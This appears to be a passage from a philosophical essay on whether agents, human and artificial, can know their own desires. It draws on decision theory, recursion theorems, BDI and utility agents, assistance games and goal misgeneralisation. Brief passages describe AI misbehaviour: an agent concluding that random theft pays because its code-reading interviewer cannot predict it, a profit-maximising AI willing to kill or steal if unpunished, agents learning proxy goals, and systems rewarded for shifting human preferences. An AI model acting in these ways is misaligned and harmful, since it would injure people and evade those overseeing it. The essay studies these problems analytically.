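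According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds the stronger view that, for a rational creature with the right concepts, being in certain mental states constitutes knowing that one is in them. For such a creature, for example, part of being in pain is believing that it is in pain. If this were true of all desires, every rational agent that understood what a desire is would be self-omniscient.

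Shoemaker has a good reply to the student's case, though it looks like a counterexample. She has the concept of a desire and draws the correct conclusions from her evidence, but doesn't know about her taste for immediate fun. Shoemaker can reply that she isn't rational about her motives. If she moved to a new town and again partied more than she expected, she would again blame the parties, while a rational person would eventually suspect herself. She isn't self-blind either, since she could be wrong about only this desire and know nearly all her others directly.

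The open-minded version of the student is a harder case for Shoemaker. She considers hidden tastes of every size, reasons without error and still can't tell which one she has. Shoemaker could answer that the example assumes her taste is hidden from her, which he says is impossible for a rational person. This is a fair answer as far as the mathematics goes, because a model can't show that its own assumptions are possible.

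Whether people have desires that reflection doesn't reveal is partly an empirical question, and the cocaine users' unwitting preference for one button suggests that they do. Parrott discusses only attitudes that respond to a person's judgements, which he takes to be Shoemaker's focus, and excludes others, such as hidden prejudices. A taste for immediate fun that persists whatever the student thinks of it may well belong with those prejudices. So the model doesn't refute Shoemaker's claim about desires that people have because they judge something worth having. It does count against extending the claim to all desires, and self-omniscience requires knowing all of them.

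### The smoker's lesion

The stubborn student is wrong about her taste, and the open-minded one doesn't know hers. The smoking-lesion problem, a puzzle from decision theory, shows that error and ignorance can lead to different choices. The puzzle assumes, contrary to fact, that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often.

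Suppose a man values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. The probability of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without it. The probability that he has the lesion is 0.6 if he smokes and 0.1 if he abstains. Evidential decision theory tells him to value each option by what he should expect if he learned that he had chosen it. For smoking, the probability of cancer is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

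and the value is 10 − 50 = −40. For abstaining, the probability is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

and the value is −12.5. The theory therefore recommends abstaining. Most people who think about the problem find this wrong, because he either has the lesion already or doesn't, and giving up something he enjoys won't remove it. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would bring about, recommends smoking.

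The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) by assuming that a rational agent knows its own beliefs and desires. The lesion affects the man's choice only by making him want to smoke. If he already knows that he has this desire, he has already learned whatever it indicates about the lesion, and his choice tells him nothing more. Suppose the desire makes the probability of the lesion 0.5. It then stays at 0.5 whether he smokes or not, and the probability of cancer is 0.425 either way. Smoking is worth 10 − 42.5 = −32.5 and abstaining is worth −42.5, so evidential decision theory now recommends smoking. (People call this the tickle defence, after the idea that the smoker can feel the urge as a kind of tickle.)

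David Lewis had already replied to this kind of defence in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He granted that the problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he thought that a decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, and that it makes sense to ask what a smoker who doesn't know his own desires should do. Evidential decision theory still recommends that such a smoker abstain.

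Lewis seems to be right. If people can be drawn to a drug without knowing it, a theory that gives good advice only to those who know their desires will fail some of the people who need it. But Eells requires the man to know only about the desire that the lesion causes, not all of his desires, and a craving for cigarettes is usually easy to notice. A man who is unaware of his desire can still value smoking at 10, because the 10 can describe what influences his choices without being something he believes about himself, just as the student's extra hour influences hers.

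Suppose instead that the man notices he wants to smoke but is wrongly certain that he wants to only because it helps him concentrate, like the smokers in the surveys. He thinks his desire has nothing to do with the lesion, so he puts the probability that he has the lesion at 0.1 whatever he does. He calculates the probability of cancer as 0.125. The table compares the three men.

| What he knows about his desire | Probability of the lesion if he smokes / abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
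|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know he has it | 0.6 / 0.1 | −40 | −12.5 |
| Knows he has it | 0.5 / 0.5 | −32.5 | −42.5 |
| Mistakes it for another desire | 0.1 / 0.1 | −2.5 | −12.5 |

An evidential decision-maker who doesn't know about his craving abstains from smoking, giving up 10 and gaining nothing in return. If he instead misidentifies the craving, he smokes, as he would if he understood himself. His confidence in the wrong explanation stops him from treating his choice as evidence about the lesion, just as knowing the right explanation would.

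Under causal decision theory, the agent's choice does not depend on self-knowledge. If the probability of the lesion is q, smoking is worth 5 − 75q and abstaining is worth −5 − 75q, so smoking is better by 10 whatever q is. A designer could therefore protect an agent from this particular mistake without giving it any more insight into its desires.

The agent would still need to know about its desires to make other decisions well. Suppose the man can pay 20 for a treatment that would certainly prevent the cancer. If he knows about his craving, he puts his risk at 42.5%, an expected loss of 42.5, and pays. If he doesn't know about it but follows causal decision theory, he smokes, takes his smoking as evidence, puts his risk at 50% and also pays. If he has mistaken his craving for a wish to concentrate, he puts his risk at 12.5% and turns the treatment down.

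## A program that contains its own source code

The student could not work out her hidden taste because she had only her behaviour to go on. A computer program can do better, since it can obtain a complete copy of its own instructions. This is possible even though a full description of a program, stored inside the program, would seem to have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever.

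### A sentence that copies itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code, the text its programmer wrote. (The name honours the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, and a recent experiment with language models borrows it.) The obvious way to write one fails. A program that prints a stored text contains both the text and an instruction to print it, so it is longer than what it prints. The course notes *The Recursion Theorem* get round this with an English sentence that works much like this one:

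> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the entire original text. The words are used first as an instruction and then as the text to copy.

In *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) builds a quine from two parts, A and B. Part B takes the code of any program M and outputs the code of a longer program, which prints M's code and then runs M on it. Part A prints B's code. When A runs first and passes its output to B, B outputs the code of a program that prints B's code and then runs B on it. That program is A followed by B, so the quine has printed its own code. The quine needs no stored copy of A, because B can construct A from the code it receives. Ohio State University's *What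 is the Recursion Theorem?* (2018) gives a three-line quine in Python.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can also use its own code in any computation it likes. Let T be a program with two inputs, the code of some program and a further input x. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program R such that, for every x,

R(x) = T(code of R, x)

R therefore does with its own code whatever T does with the code it receives. R is built by adding T to the end of the quine. Part A now prints the code of B and T together, B turns this into the code of all three parts, and T receives the result along with x. A computer can build R from any T, so a programmer can write as if there were an instruction for "get my own code". If T searches a program's code for lines that begin with "GOAL" and prints them, R prints its own goals.

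*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, seems to contradict this. It claims that an agent "can't fit inside its own head", because a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent. Yet in one of its examples, an agent has its own source code by quining. The claim is right about an agent's complete state, including everything in its memory at a given moment. A separate record of all that would leave no room for anything else, unless the contents were repetitive enough to compress. Source code is different because it stays fixed while the program runs and may be tiny compared with the memory the program uses.

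### A program that does the opposite

Having one's own code is not the same as knowing what it will do. Suppose a program has to choose between tea and coffee, and a programmer has given it a predictor P, which takes a program's code and outputs the drink that program will choose. The program follows three steps:

1. Get my own code.
2. Run P on it.
3. If P outputs "tea", choose coffee. If P outputs "coffee", choose tea.

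The program chooses coffee if P outputs "tea" and tea if P outputs "coffee", so P is wrong either way. The only other possibility is that P never finishes, and then the program never chooses. Hadzilacos uses a machine of this kind to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will accept the input.

Replacing P with a better predictor Q doesn't help, because the result is a new program that does the opposite of what Q predicts. Q is therefore wrong about the new program, even if it is right about the old one. P also can't succeed by running the program to see what happens, because the program would run P, which would run the program, and so on without end.

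An observer who sees P output "tea" knows that the program will choose coffee. The program could draw the same conclusion by reading step 3 after P has finished. So the program can know what it is about to choose, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge to choose something else.

*Embedded Agency* compares such cases to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road differently, so no map can be accurate. Predicting probabilities can avoid this problem. If P predicts that the program will choose tea with probability p, and the program then chooses tea with probability 1 − p, the prediction p = ½ is correct. The survey also describes reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult them. They avoid contradiction by randomising their answers where a definite answer would be wrong. But no ordinary computer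 can do everything such an oracle does, and the agents in these models need unlimited processing power.

If a program instead chooses whatever P outputs, "tea" and "coffee" are both correct predictions, and whoever controls P controls the choice. People who accept a swapped photograph and later choose that face are a little like this program, because falsely reporting a preference helps give them that preference.

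### No test that works on every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the argument from single choices to almost anything a program might do. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as always choosing tea, rather than of its text, such as being ten lines long. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't.

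Hadzilacos proves this with another program that gets its own code. Suppose a program D could tell, for every program, whether it always chooses tea. Then we could write a program that runs D on its own code and chooses coffee if D outputs "yes" and tea if D outputs "no". D would be wrong about this program, so D can't exist. For a different property, the program behaves like one that lacks the property if D outputs "yes", and like one that has it if D outputs "no".

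The theorem rules out a single method that predicts what every program will do, but a given program may still know some fact about itself. That fact may be obvious. For example, if a program's only instruction is to choose tea, its code shows that it will choose tea.

The theorem also assumes that D always gives a definite answer. A checker that may output "don't know" can leave some programs undecided and never be wrong, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out infallibility. The theorem also concerns idealised programs with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many possible states, so someone could in principle check them all, as the engineer did with the cleaning robot's 27 combinations of goals. This would take far too long for a large machine, but a designer has to understand only one program, and can write it in a form that makes its behaviour easy to prove things about.

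### What the program wants

Whether these limits apply to desires depends on what a desire is. For the behaviourists whom Dietrich and List criticise, preferring tea to coffee means that one would choose tea over coffee. On that view, knowing one's preferences requires predicting one's choices. The program that defies P has a preference, since there is a drink it will choose, but P can't correctly predict which. The program is not self-omniscient, at least until it has gone past P's answer and read step 3.

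If a desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, the agent may be able to look it up. The cleaning robot reads its goals from a register without predicting where it will go next. The contrary program can similarly read step 3 of its own code and learn that it is disposed to defy P. It can do this before it runs P, so it is natural to say that it knows what it wants before it knows which drink it will end up with.

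A line labelled "GOAL" is not a desire if the rest of the program never uses it, because the line then has no effect on what the program does. A program that takes such a line for a desire is wrong. To know that a stored state is a desire, an agent needs to know something about how it affects behaviour, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding this out. This problem matters little for an agent with a simple enough design. If the only instruction that chooses anything picks the option with the highest stored value, a line or two of reasoning is enough to show that the values guide the agent's choices. Designers who write an agent's goal down explicitly are relying on a structure of this kind.

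### Half a million preferences from a thousand numbers

An agent might have too many desires to list even if it can look up each one. With 1,000 options, the number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

and the agent may have a preference about every pair. A table of these preferences would need 499,500 binary digits, one for each pair. But suppose the agent gives each option a different numerical value and prefers whichever option has the higher one. Then 1,000 stored values generate all 499,500 preferences. If only the order matters, a ranked list is enough. At ten binary digits per option, the list takes 10,000 digits, about 2% of the size of the table. The advantage grows with the number of options, since doubling the options doubles the number of values but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

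The agent can compress its preferences in this way only if they are consistent. The three-module agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A has no such values, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. An agent whose preferences followed no pattern would have to store something close to the full table.

An agent with 1,000 stored values seems to know a preference it has never worked out if it only has to compare two of those numbers. Most people have never considered whether 731 is greater than 318, but it would be odd to deny that they know it. Self-omniscience in this sense is easy to achieve, but it becomes less plausible as the calculation gets longer. Suppose the agent values a basket of goods at the sum of the values of its contents. It can easily say which of two baskets it prefers. But to find its favourite among all the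 baskets it can afford, it may have to search through a vast number of combinations, and until it has done so it is hard to maintain that it knows the answer.

*Embedded Agency* calls this gap logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent that knows its values and its options also knows everything that follows from them, which is true of no real agent. A defender of self-omniscience can reply that the favourite basket is a consequence of the agent's desires and not a further desire. This is reasonable if the agent hasn't yet formed any disposition to get that basket, but it means giving up the behaviourist view that the agent already prefers whichever basket it would end up choosing.

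An agent also has no general way to tell whether it has found the shortest description of its own preferences. Hadzilacos supposes that a program could produce an endless list of programs, each the shortest that behaves as it does. Someone could then write a program R that gets its own code, goes through the list until it finds a program longer than R, and does exactly what that program does. R would be shorter and behave the same way, so the longer program should not have been on the list. Therefore no program can produce such a list. The same problem affects Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, which depends on the length of a shortest program. An agent can recognise a short description of itself, but often can't prove that there is no shorter one.

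### Deciding what one already expects to do

Some philosophers think that too much self-prediction would make decisions impossible. Isaac Levi's slogan is that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker defends a weaker version and concludes that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. If a brain scan has made a woman certain that she will take a job, Baker thinks she can't rationally deliberate about whether to take it, because there would be no point. An omniscient agent would have evidence like this about everything it was ever going to do, so it couldn't rationally deliberate about anything. But a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.

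Baker argues against the theory, associated with the philosopher Michael Smith, that people ought to do whatever they would do or advise if they were fully informed and perfectly rational. If Baker is right, the theory relies on an adviser who could not exist.

David Hunt objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that only a fatalist would infer "I can't avoid taking the job" from "I will take the job". Baker replies that an omniscient, perfectly rational agent would have to reason like a fatalist. She can't rationally give up a certainty that rests on conclusive evidence, and she can't coherently decide against what she is certain she will do. Since she can't decide to turn the job down, turning it down is not in her power. This reply is fairly persuasive about perfect agents, but it depends on their being unable to revise their certainty. Baker grants that someone who merely expects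 not to finish a paper, because she has no firm deadline, still has good reason to think about whether to finish it, since she might show more resolve this time.

Another suggestion is that the agent could set the prediction aside while she decides, as a teacher marking essays ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music. Baker answers that the teacher has a reason to ignore this, because it is irrelevant and might bias him. Unlike ordinary agents, the ideal adviser can't have such a reason under Smith's theory, because the theory defines the right answer as whatever she would choose when considering all the information.

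Baker also allows an agent to know what she will do because she has decided to do it. If an agent compares its stored values for tea and coffee and concludes that it will choose tea, it has predicted its choice by deliberating. Knowing the values beforehand didn't make this any less of a decision. An addict can likewise know that he wants both to take the drug and to quit, and still have to decide. Self-omniscience about desires therefore doesn't rule out deliberation, unless a desire is just a fact about what the agent will choose.

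White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* limits Levi's slogan in a different way. Someone lying in bed in the morning may judge that she will probably stay there. If she treats this as a reason to get up, and gets up, she has destroyed her own evidence. White agrees with Levi and Wolfgang Spohn that such a prediction has no bearing on the choice she is making, but the argument doesn't cover choices she will face later. Whether she can even assign a probability to her current choice while she deliberates is more controversial, and Alan Hájek replies to Levi in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

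White's main example is a daughter deciding whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind phone call would be best, but the daughter knows from experience that she will probably say something cruel once they are talking. White thinks the daughter may well do better to send an email. Berislav Marušić would call this evasive, because she is predicting what she will say when she ought to be deciding what to say. White replies that the daughter can accept full responsibility for what she would say and still doubt that a resolution made now would last.

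People can also use predictions about themselves as excuses. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has confided in him, and he reasons that since he will betray her sooner or later, he may as well do it now and get a laugh. On White's account, a person may settle for second best only for reasons that don't conflict with doing what is best. Sparing a mother's feelings is a reason for both the email and a kind phone call, so a person who predicts they won't make the call may settle for the email. Getting a laugh conflicts with keeping the friend's secret, so Pierre's prediction doesn't justify betraying her, even though he understands his own tendencies as the email writer does.

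### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Baker's woman with the brain scan has a counterpart in formal models of decision-making. In many such models, an agent works out what to expect if it takes each action. If it is certain it will take one action, it gives every other action a probability of zero. Calculating what would follow from one of those other actions then means dividing by zero, so the result is undefined.

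*Embedded Agency* gives a stranger example, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a complete description of its world, in which it gets whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it searches for a proof of this statement, S: "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise.

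S looks false, so the agent ought to find no proof and take the ten. But in standard logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. The agent can reason as follows:

1. If S is provable, I will find the proof and take the five.
2. If I take the five, I get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. If I take the five, I don't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

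Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So given enough time, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the five dollars. Thinking longer won't correct this choice, because S is now true.

The agent wants money, and it may know this. But it is mistaken about what would happen if it took the ten dollars, partly because it knows so much about itself. An observer judging by its choice would conclude that it preferred five dollars to ten, so this is another case in which a revealed preference is misleading.

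*Embedded Agency* uses the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, not to predict that intelligent machines will make this mistake. Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do often doesn't help. It might believe that it would take an unusual action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and avoid the action for that reason alone. It works better to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. It can do this by taking a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is close to the rule of the program that defied P.

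An agent that learns by trying random actions can still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals at random, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted the theft and may treat it as a one-off. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made stealing part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

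The survey also points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. This becomes a practical problem when the agent builds a more capable successor or changes itself. If it can't write out exactly what it wants, it will struggle to make sure the successor wants the same thing.

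## An agent whose goal is written down

A designer can avoid the problem of unclear goals by writing the goal first, storing it where the agent can read it, and letting nothing else drive the agent's choices. The cleaning robot's register was a simple example. The best-developed designs of this kind are the utility-maximising agent and the belief-desire-intention agent.

### Ten points a parcel

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a utility-maximising agent takes the action with the highest expected number. As Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and transitive if an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The three-module agent's circular preferences are not transitive.

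Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for each parcel it delivers and loses 1 for each minute it takes. With p parcels and t minutes, its utility is

U = 10p − t

The robot has only one instruction for choosing routes, which is to pick the route with the highest expected U. When someone asks the robot what it wants, it prints the formula. This answer states its final goal exactly, and it is true because the robot uses the same formula to choose routes.

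The robot can go by the river, delivering five parcels in 30 minutes, or over the hill, delivering three in 14. The river route is worth 50 − 30 = 20 and the hill route 30 − 14 = 16, so it prefers the river. Although it knows its final goal perfectly, it has to calculate these values to find out which route it prefers. Its preference also depends on its beliefs. If it believes there is a probability q that a bridge on the river route is closed, and a closure would add 20 minutes, the expected value of the river route is 20 − 20q, so it prefers the river only if q is below 0.2.

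*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a paper on machine agency, describes how such preferences arise. General desires combine with beliefs to produce specific ones, so a hungry rabbit that comes to believe there is salad nearby acquires a desire to eat the salad. The robot likewise acquires its desire for the river route by working out that the route serves its goal. Until then the desire did not exist, so the robot could not have failed to know about it, as with the favourite basket of goods. If the bridge turns out to be closed, the robot had a false belief about the bridge but still knew what it wanted, like the passenger on the bus to Albuquerque.

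The same paper argues that an agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but can get new desires only from its existing desires or from an outside influence such as a programmer. This is plausible for a robot that makes every choice using one formula. All its desires would then trace back to U, and it could log each new one as it calculated it.

### A list of goals

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) applies it to an air traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system might need to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and keep the runway as busy as possible, and it may be unable to do all three. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its objectives, and its intentions are the course of action it has currently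 chosen.

Rao and Georgeff separate intentions from desires because thinking takes time. A system that reconsidered everything at each step might still be deliberating when the aircraft arrived, while one that never reconsidered would follow plans that no longer made sense. Their agent therefore commits to a plan and reconsiders it only under certain conditions. Its desires may conflict, but its intentions must be consistent.

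A BDI version of the delivery robot might have three goals on its list: parcel 17 is at Mill Lane, parcel 22 is at the school, and the battery is above 20%. *BDI Agent Architectures*, by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes the cycle such agents repeat. The robot updates its beliefs from its sensors, searches a library of plans for one that suits the situation, adopts that plan as an intention and carries out the next step. When asked what it wants, it reads out the list. It can also report what it is doing now and which goal this serves. Unlike the first robot, it can't say how many minutes parcel 17 is worth unless the designer adds priorities to the goals, as some BDI programming languages allow.

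The kind of goal also affects what the robot can report. "Parcel 17 is at Mill Lane" describes a state of the world, and the robot drops this goal once it believes the parcel is there. "Drive to Mill Lane and open the hatch" describes a procedure, which the robot may carry out even if somebody has already taken the parcel. A robot with only the second goal can report exactly what it will do, but it has no record of the trip's purpose.

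The list can also be incomplete. Rao and Georgeff point out that a system could generate its desires when it needs them instead of storing them. Rao (1996) observes that working BDI systems have tended to keep beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, so there is usually a stored list to read. But plans can also respond directly to a change in the agent's beliefs. If the robot's plan library has a rule to stop whenever a dog appears, the robot is disposed to stop for dogs, although no goal on the list mentions them. To give a complete answer about its desires, the robot would also have to consult its plan library.

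A complete and truthful answer may still be of little use to the person asking. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people to imagine a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one scenario, the user tells it to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher without them. Participants rated the usefulness of possible explanations out of 5. Explanations that only named the robot's overall goal averaged 1.59, while those that gave the relevant circumstances, such as the dishwasher door being closed, averaged 4.38.

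Wang and colleagues then wrote a program that produces the better kind of explanation. It collects the conditions attached to the robot's current plan, and to any larger plans it is part of, and finds the next action that will change one of those conditions. The robot therefore explains itself using the same stored items that led it to act, a record that the split-brain patient who made up the story about the dirty chicken shed didn't have.

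### What counts as a parcel

The robot can't use a formula that mentions parcels until some part of the robot determines what counts as a parcel. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency (2025)* treats a goal as a description, separate from the desire itself. This helps in thinking about the robot because a description can be wrong.

According to *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a thermostat is disposed only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. It has no desire about the room, although people say that it wants to keep the room comfortable. If the sun is shining on the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cool.

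Suppose the delivery robot uses a camera program to recognise parcels, and the program also accepts shoeboxes. The robot picks up a shoebox left out for recycling. If it would put the box down on finding no address label, it wants parcels and was briefly wrong about the box. But if the camera program alone determines what the robot collects, neither a missing label nor a complaint will change what it does. It is then disposed to collect boxes that look a certain way, and the word "parcel" in its formula misdescribes its goal. It could avoid error by reporting that it wants "whatever my detector accepts", but that report would not be very informative.

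Sometimes the written goal describes the machine's desire accurately but leaves out much of what its designer wanted. Hibbard imagines a chief executive telling a powerful AI to maximise profits. Most people would take this to mean profits without killing or stealing, but a machine that follows the instruction literally will do either if it can escape the legal consequences. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) gives more familiar examples. A system that maximises the share of cases it classifies correctly may discriminate against some groups, and a social network that maximises positive feedback may polarise its users. These machines could know their own goals perfectly, but their designers failed to state all that they wanted, because they forgot part of it or didn't know it.

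Hibbard thinks people can't adequately describe their values in any set of rules, and that machines should learn these values statistically. But a machine that does so may know less about its own values. Suppose the delivery company replaces the fixed 10 points with a value that a neural network gives each parcel, and trains the network on customer complaints. The network might give a box of medicine 14 points and a catalogue 6. If people in rich streets complain more, it may also favour parcels going there, although none of its thousands of numerical weights is labelled "rich streets". The robot would then know how much it values each parcel but not that it favours rich streets.

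The robot could find out by running the network on a thousand imaginary parcels that differ only in their addresses, though it would have to think of testing addresses first. This is self-interpretation, but with much better evidence than people have, since Katherine can't try out a thousand versions of her life to see which she would choose.

Learned desires are still uncommon in BDI agents, and usually hard to read. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, list 15 systems that use machine learning to represent desires. Nine of them store the desires as vectors, which are strings of numbers with no plain meaning. (Several of these systems model what some other agent wants.)

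### The robot that learned to like red

The robot described so far consults its formula whenever it chooses a route. In reinforcement learning, designers often use such a formula only for training. The robot tries different actions, a separate program uses the formula to score them, and the training process adjusts the robot's network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Once training ends, the robot can work without the scoring program. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, warns that an agent trained this way may not have adopted the score, or reward, as its goal.

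If every parcel in the training warehouse were red, a robot that pursues parcels and one that pursues red things would behave identically there. If each delivered 1,000 parcels in 3,000 minutes, both would score 7,000, so their scores would not distinguish them. In the street, a robot that had learned to pursue red things would take a red toy over the brown parcel beside it.

The robot's documentation still gives the goal as 10 points per parcel, but like the line labelled "GOAL" that the rest of the program never used, it doesn't affect what the robot does. If the robot's self-reports come from the documentation, it will report a desire for parcels that it doesn't have and miss its actual desire. Kate made a similar mistake when she took her therapist's word about her mother.

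Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes an agent trained to collect a coin. In new levels, it still got past the obstacles but no longer went after the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* recounts another experiment, in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes with keys. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

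*Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* counts a system as a case only if it can still achieve the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. This can happen even when the reward was written correctly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization (2024)*, the problem requires either training that was too narrow or a proxy that matches the goal in training but differs from it later. Training with parcels of every colour would remove the confusion about red. But the parcels may also all have been square, or indoors, and designers can't vary everything.

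It is harder to show what a system has learned to want instead. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)* objects that nobody can yet demonstrate conclusively that these systems learned a different goal, and that it is often hard to tell whether a system has the wrong goal or lacks ability. The delivery robot might be bad at recognising brown parcels. The company could check by asking it to sort parcels from toys. If it sorts them correctly and still delivers the toys, recognition isn't the problem. Even then, "it wants red things" is only one reading of its behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows many others. The experiments are good evidence that a reward doesn't settle which goal an agent learns, but weaker evidence of what that goal is.

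Making the robot more capable wouldn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent's learned model of reward is biased, predicting the results of its actions more accurately may only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The robot with the explicit formula could make the same mistake, because its parcel detector could also have learned from red parcels alone. But the mistake would be confined to the detector, which engineers can test and replace without changing the formula, and the robot would still weigh parcels against minutes correctly. A robot trained as a whole may have no separate detector to replace. Researchers have tried training language models to report what they learned, which might help with agents whose goals can't be read directly.

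### Working for an objective it doesn't know

Some designers deliberately leave the machine uncertain about what it should achieve. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and aim to maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows it fully. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)* writes the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's objective. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the human.

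Suppose the delivery robot now works for Maria, who is either patient or in a hurry. If she is patient, her objective is the original 10p − t, which makes the river route worth 20 and the hill route 16. If she is in a hurry, each minute subtracts 2, so the river route is worth −10 and the hill route 2. If the robot considers both equally likely, the river route has an expected value of 5 and the hill route 9.

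It could also spend a minute asking her. If she is patient, it then takes the river route and gets 19. If she is in a hurry, it takes the hill route and gets 0. The average is 9.5, so asking is better than choosing either route straight away. If it were 95% sure that she was patient, it would expect 18.5 from taking the river route straight away and 18.05 from asking, so it wouldn't ask.

The robot can also learn from what Maria does, though *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that what it learns depends on how she would have behaved in other circumstances. Suppose Maria looks at her watch 90% of the time when she is in a hurry and 30% when she isn't. Seeing her do it raises the probability that she is in a hurry from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If she looked at her watch constantly out of habit, whether or not she was in a hurry, the probability would stay at 0.5.

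Early assistance games used around ten or fewer numbers to describe what the human might want. *AssistanceZero (2025)* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in an environment like the building game Minecraft, which brings the method closer to realistic tasks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games (2026)* lets the human's preference change over time, so the assistant has to keep learning.

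This robot is disposed to serve whatever objective Maria has, and it can know this about itself from the start, even though it doesn't know what her objective is. Similarly, a waiter who wants to bring a customer whatever she would like knows his own desires when he asks for her order. One could say that the robot doesn't know its own desires, because it and Maria are maximising the same reward function and it doesn't know what that function values. But suppose Maria is patient in the morning and in a hurry by noon. If the robot had a patient objective of its own, it would keep taking the river route. Instead, it switches to the hill once it notices the change, because it is disposed to serve her objective.

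The robot can therefore be self-omniscient while depending on a human who isn't. Assistance games assume that the human knows the objective, but Katherine couldn't have told a robot whether she wanted a second child, and many people in the choice blindness experiments would have confirmed the wrong photograph. A robot that relied on their answers would learn their mistakes as well as their preferences. Ward adds that people's preferences change, partly through their dealings with AI systems, and that methods which treat preferences as fixed may unintentionally reward a system for influencing them. The choice blindness experiments show that a small influence might be enough.

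*The Specification Trap (2025)* makes the deeper objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, she has no utility function for the robot to find. The robot would know that it wanted to serve Maria's objective but would wrongly assume that she had one.

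### Deciding who the agent is

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but Conitzer argues that designers of AI systems have to choose them, often on behalf of several people at once. He suggests asking each person for relative judgements, such as how many patients of one type are as valuable to save as 100 of another, and combining the answers into a single objective.

Even one person's answers may conflict. Suppose a manager at the delivery company values an express parcel as much as two ordinary ones, and an ordinary parcel as much as 10 minutes. An express parcel should then be worth 2 × 10 = 20 minutes. If she says 15, no utility function of this simple kind can match all three answers, and someone has to change one before the robot can have a consistent goal. The designer's decision creates the robot's true preference, so it can't be found in her answers. Conitzer admits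 that the method has serious limits, including its assumption that values simply add up.

Conitzer also argues that designers must decide where one agent ends and another begins. Cars of the same make may share software and learn from one another's data, which makes them look like parts of one system. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundary can also vary by issue, as when each car protects its own passengers but shares all its data. He adds that erasing a system's memory when it starts to represent a new user might count as creating a new agent.

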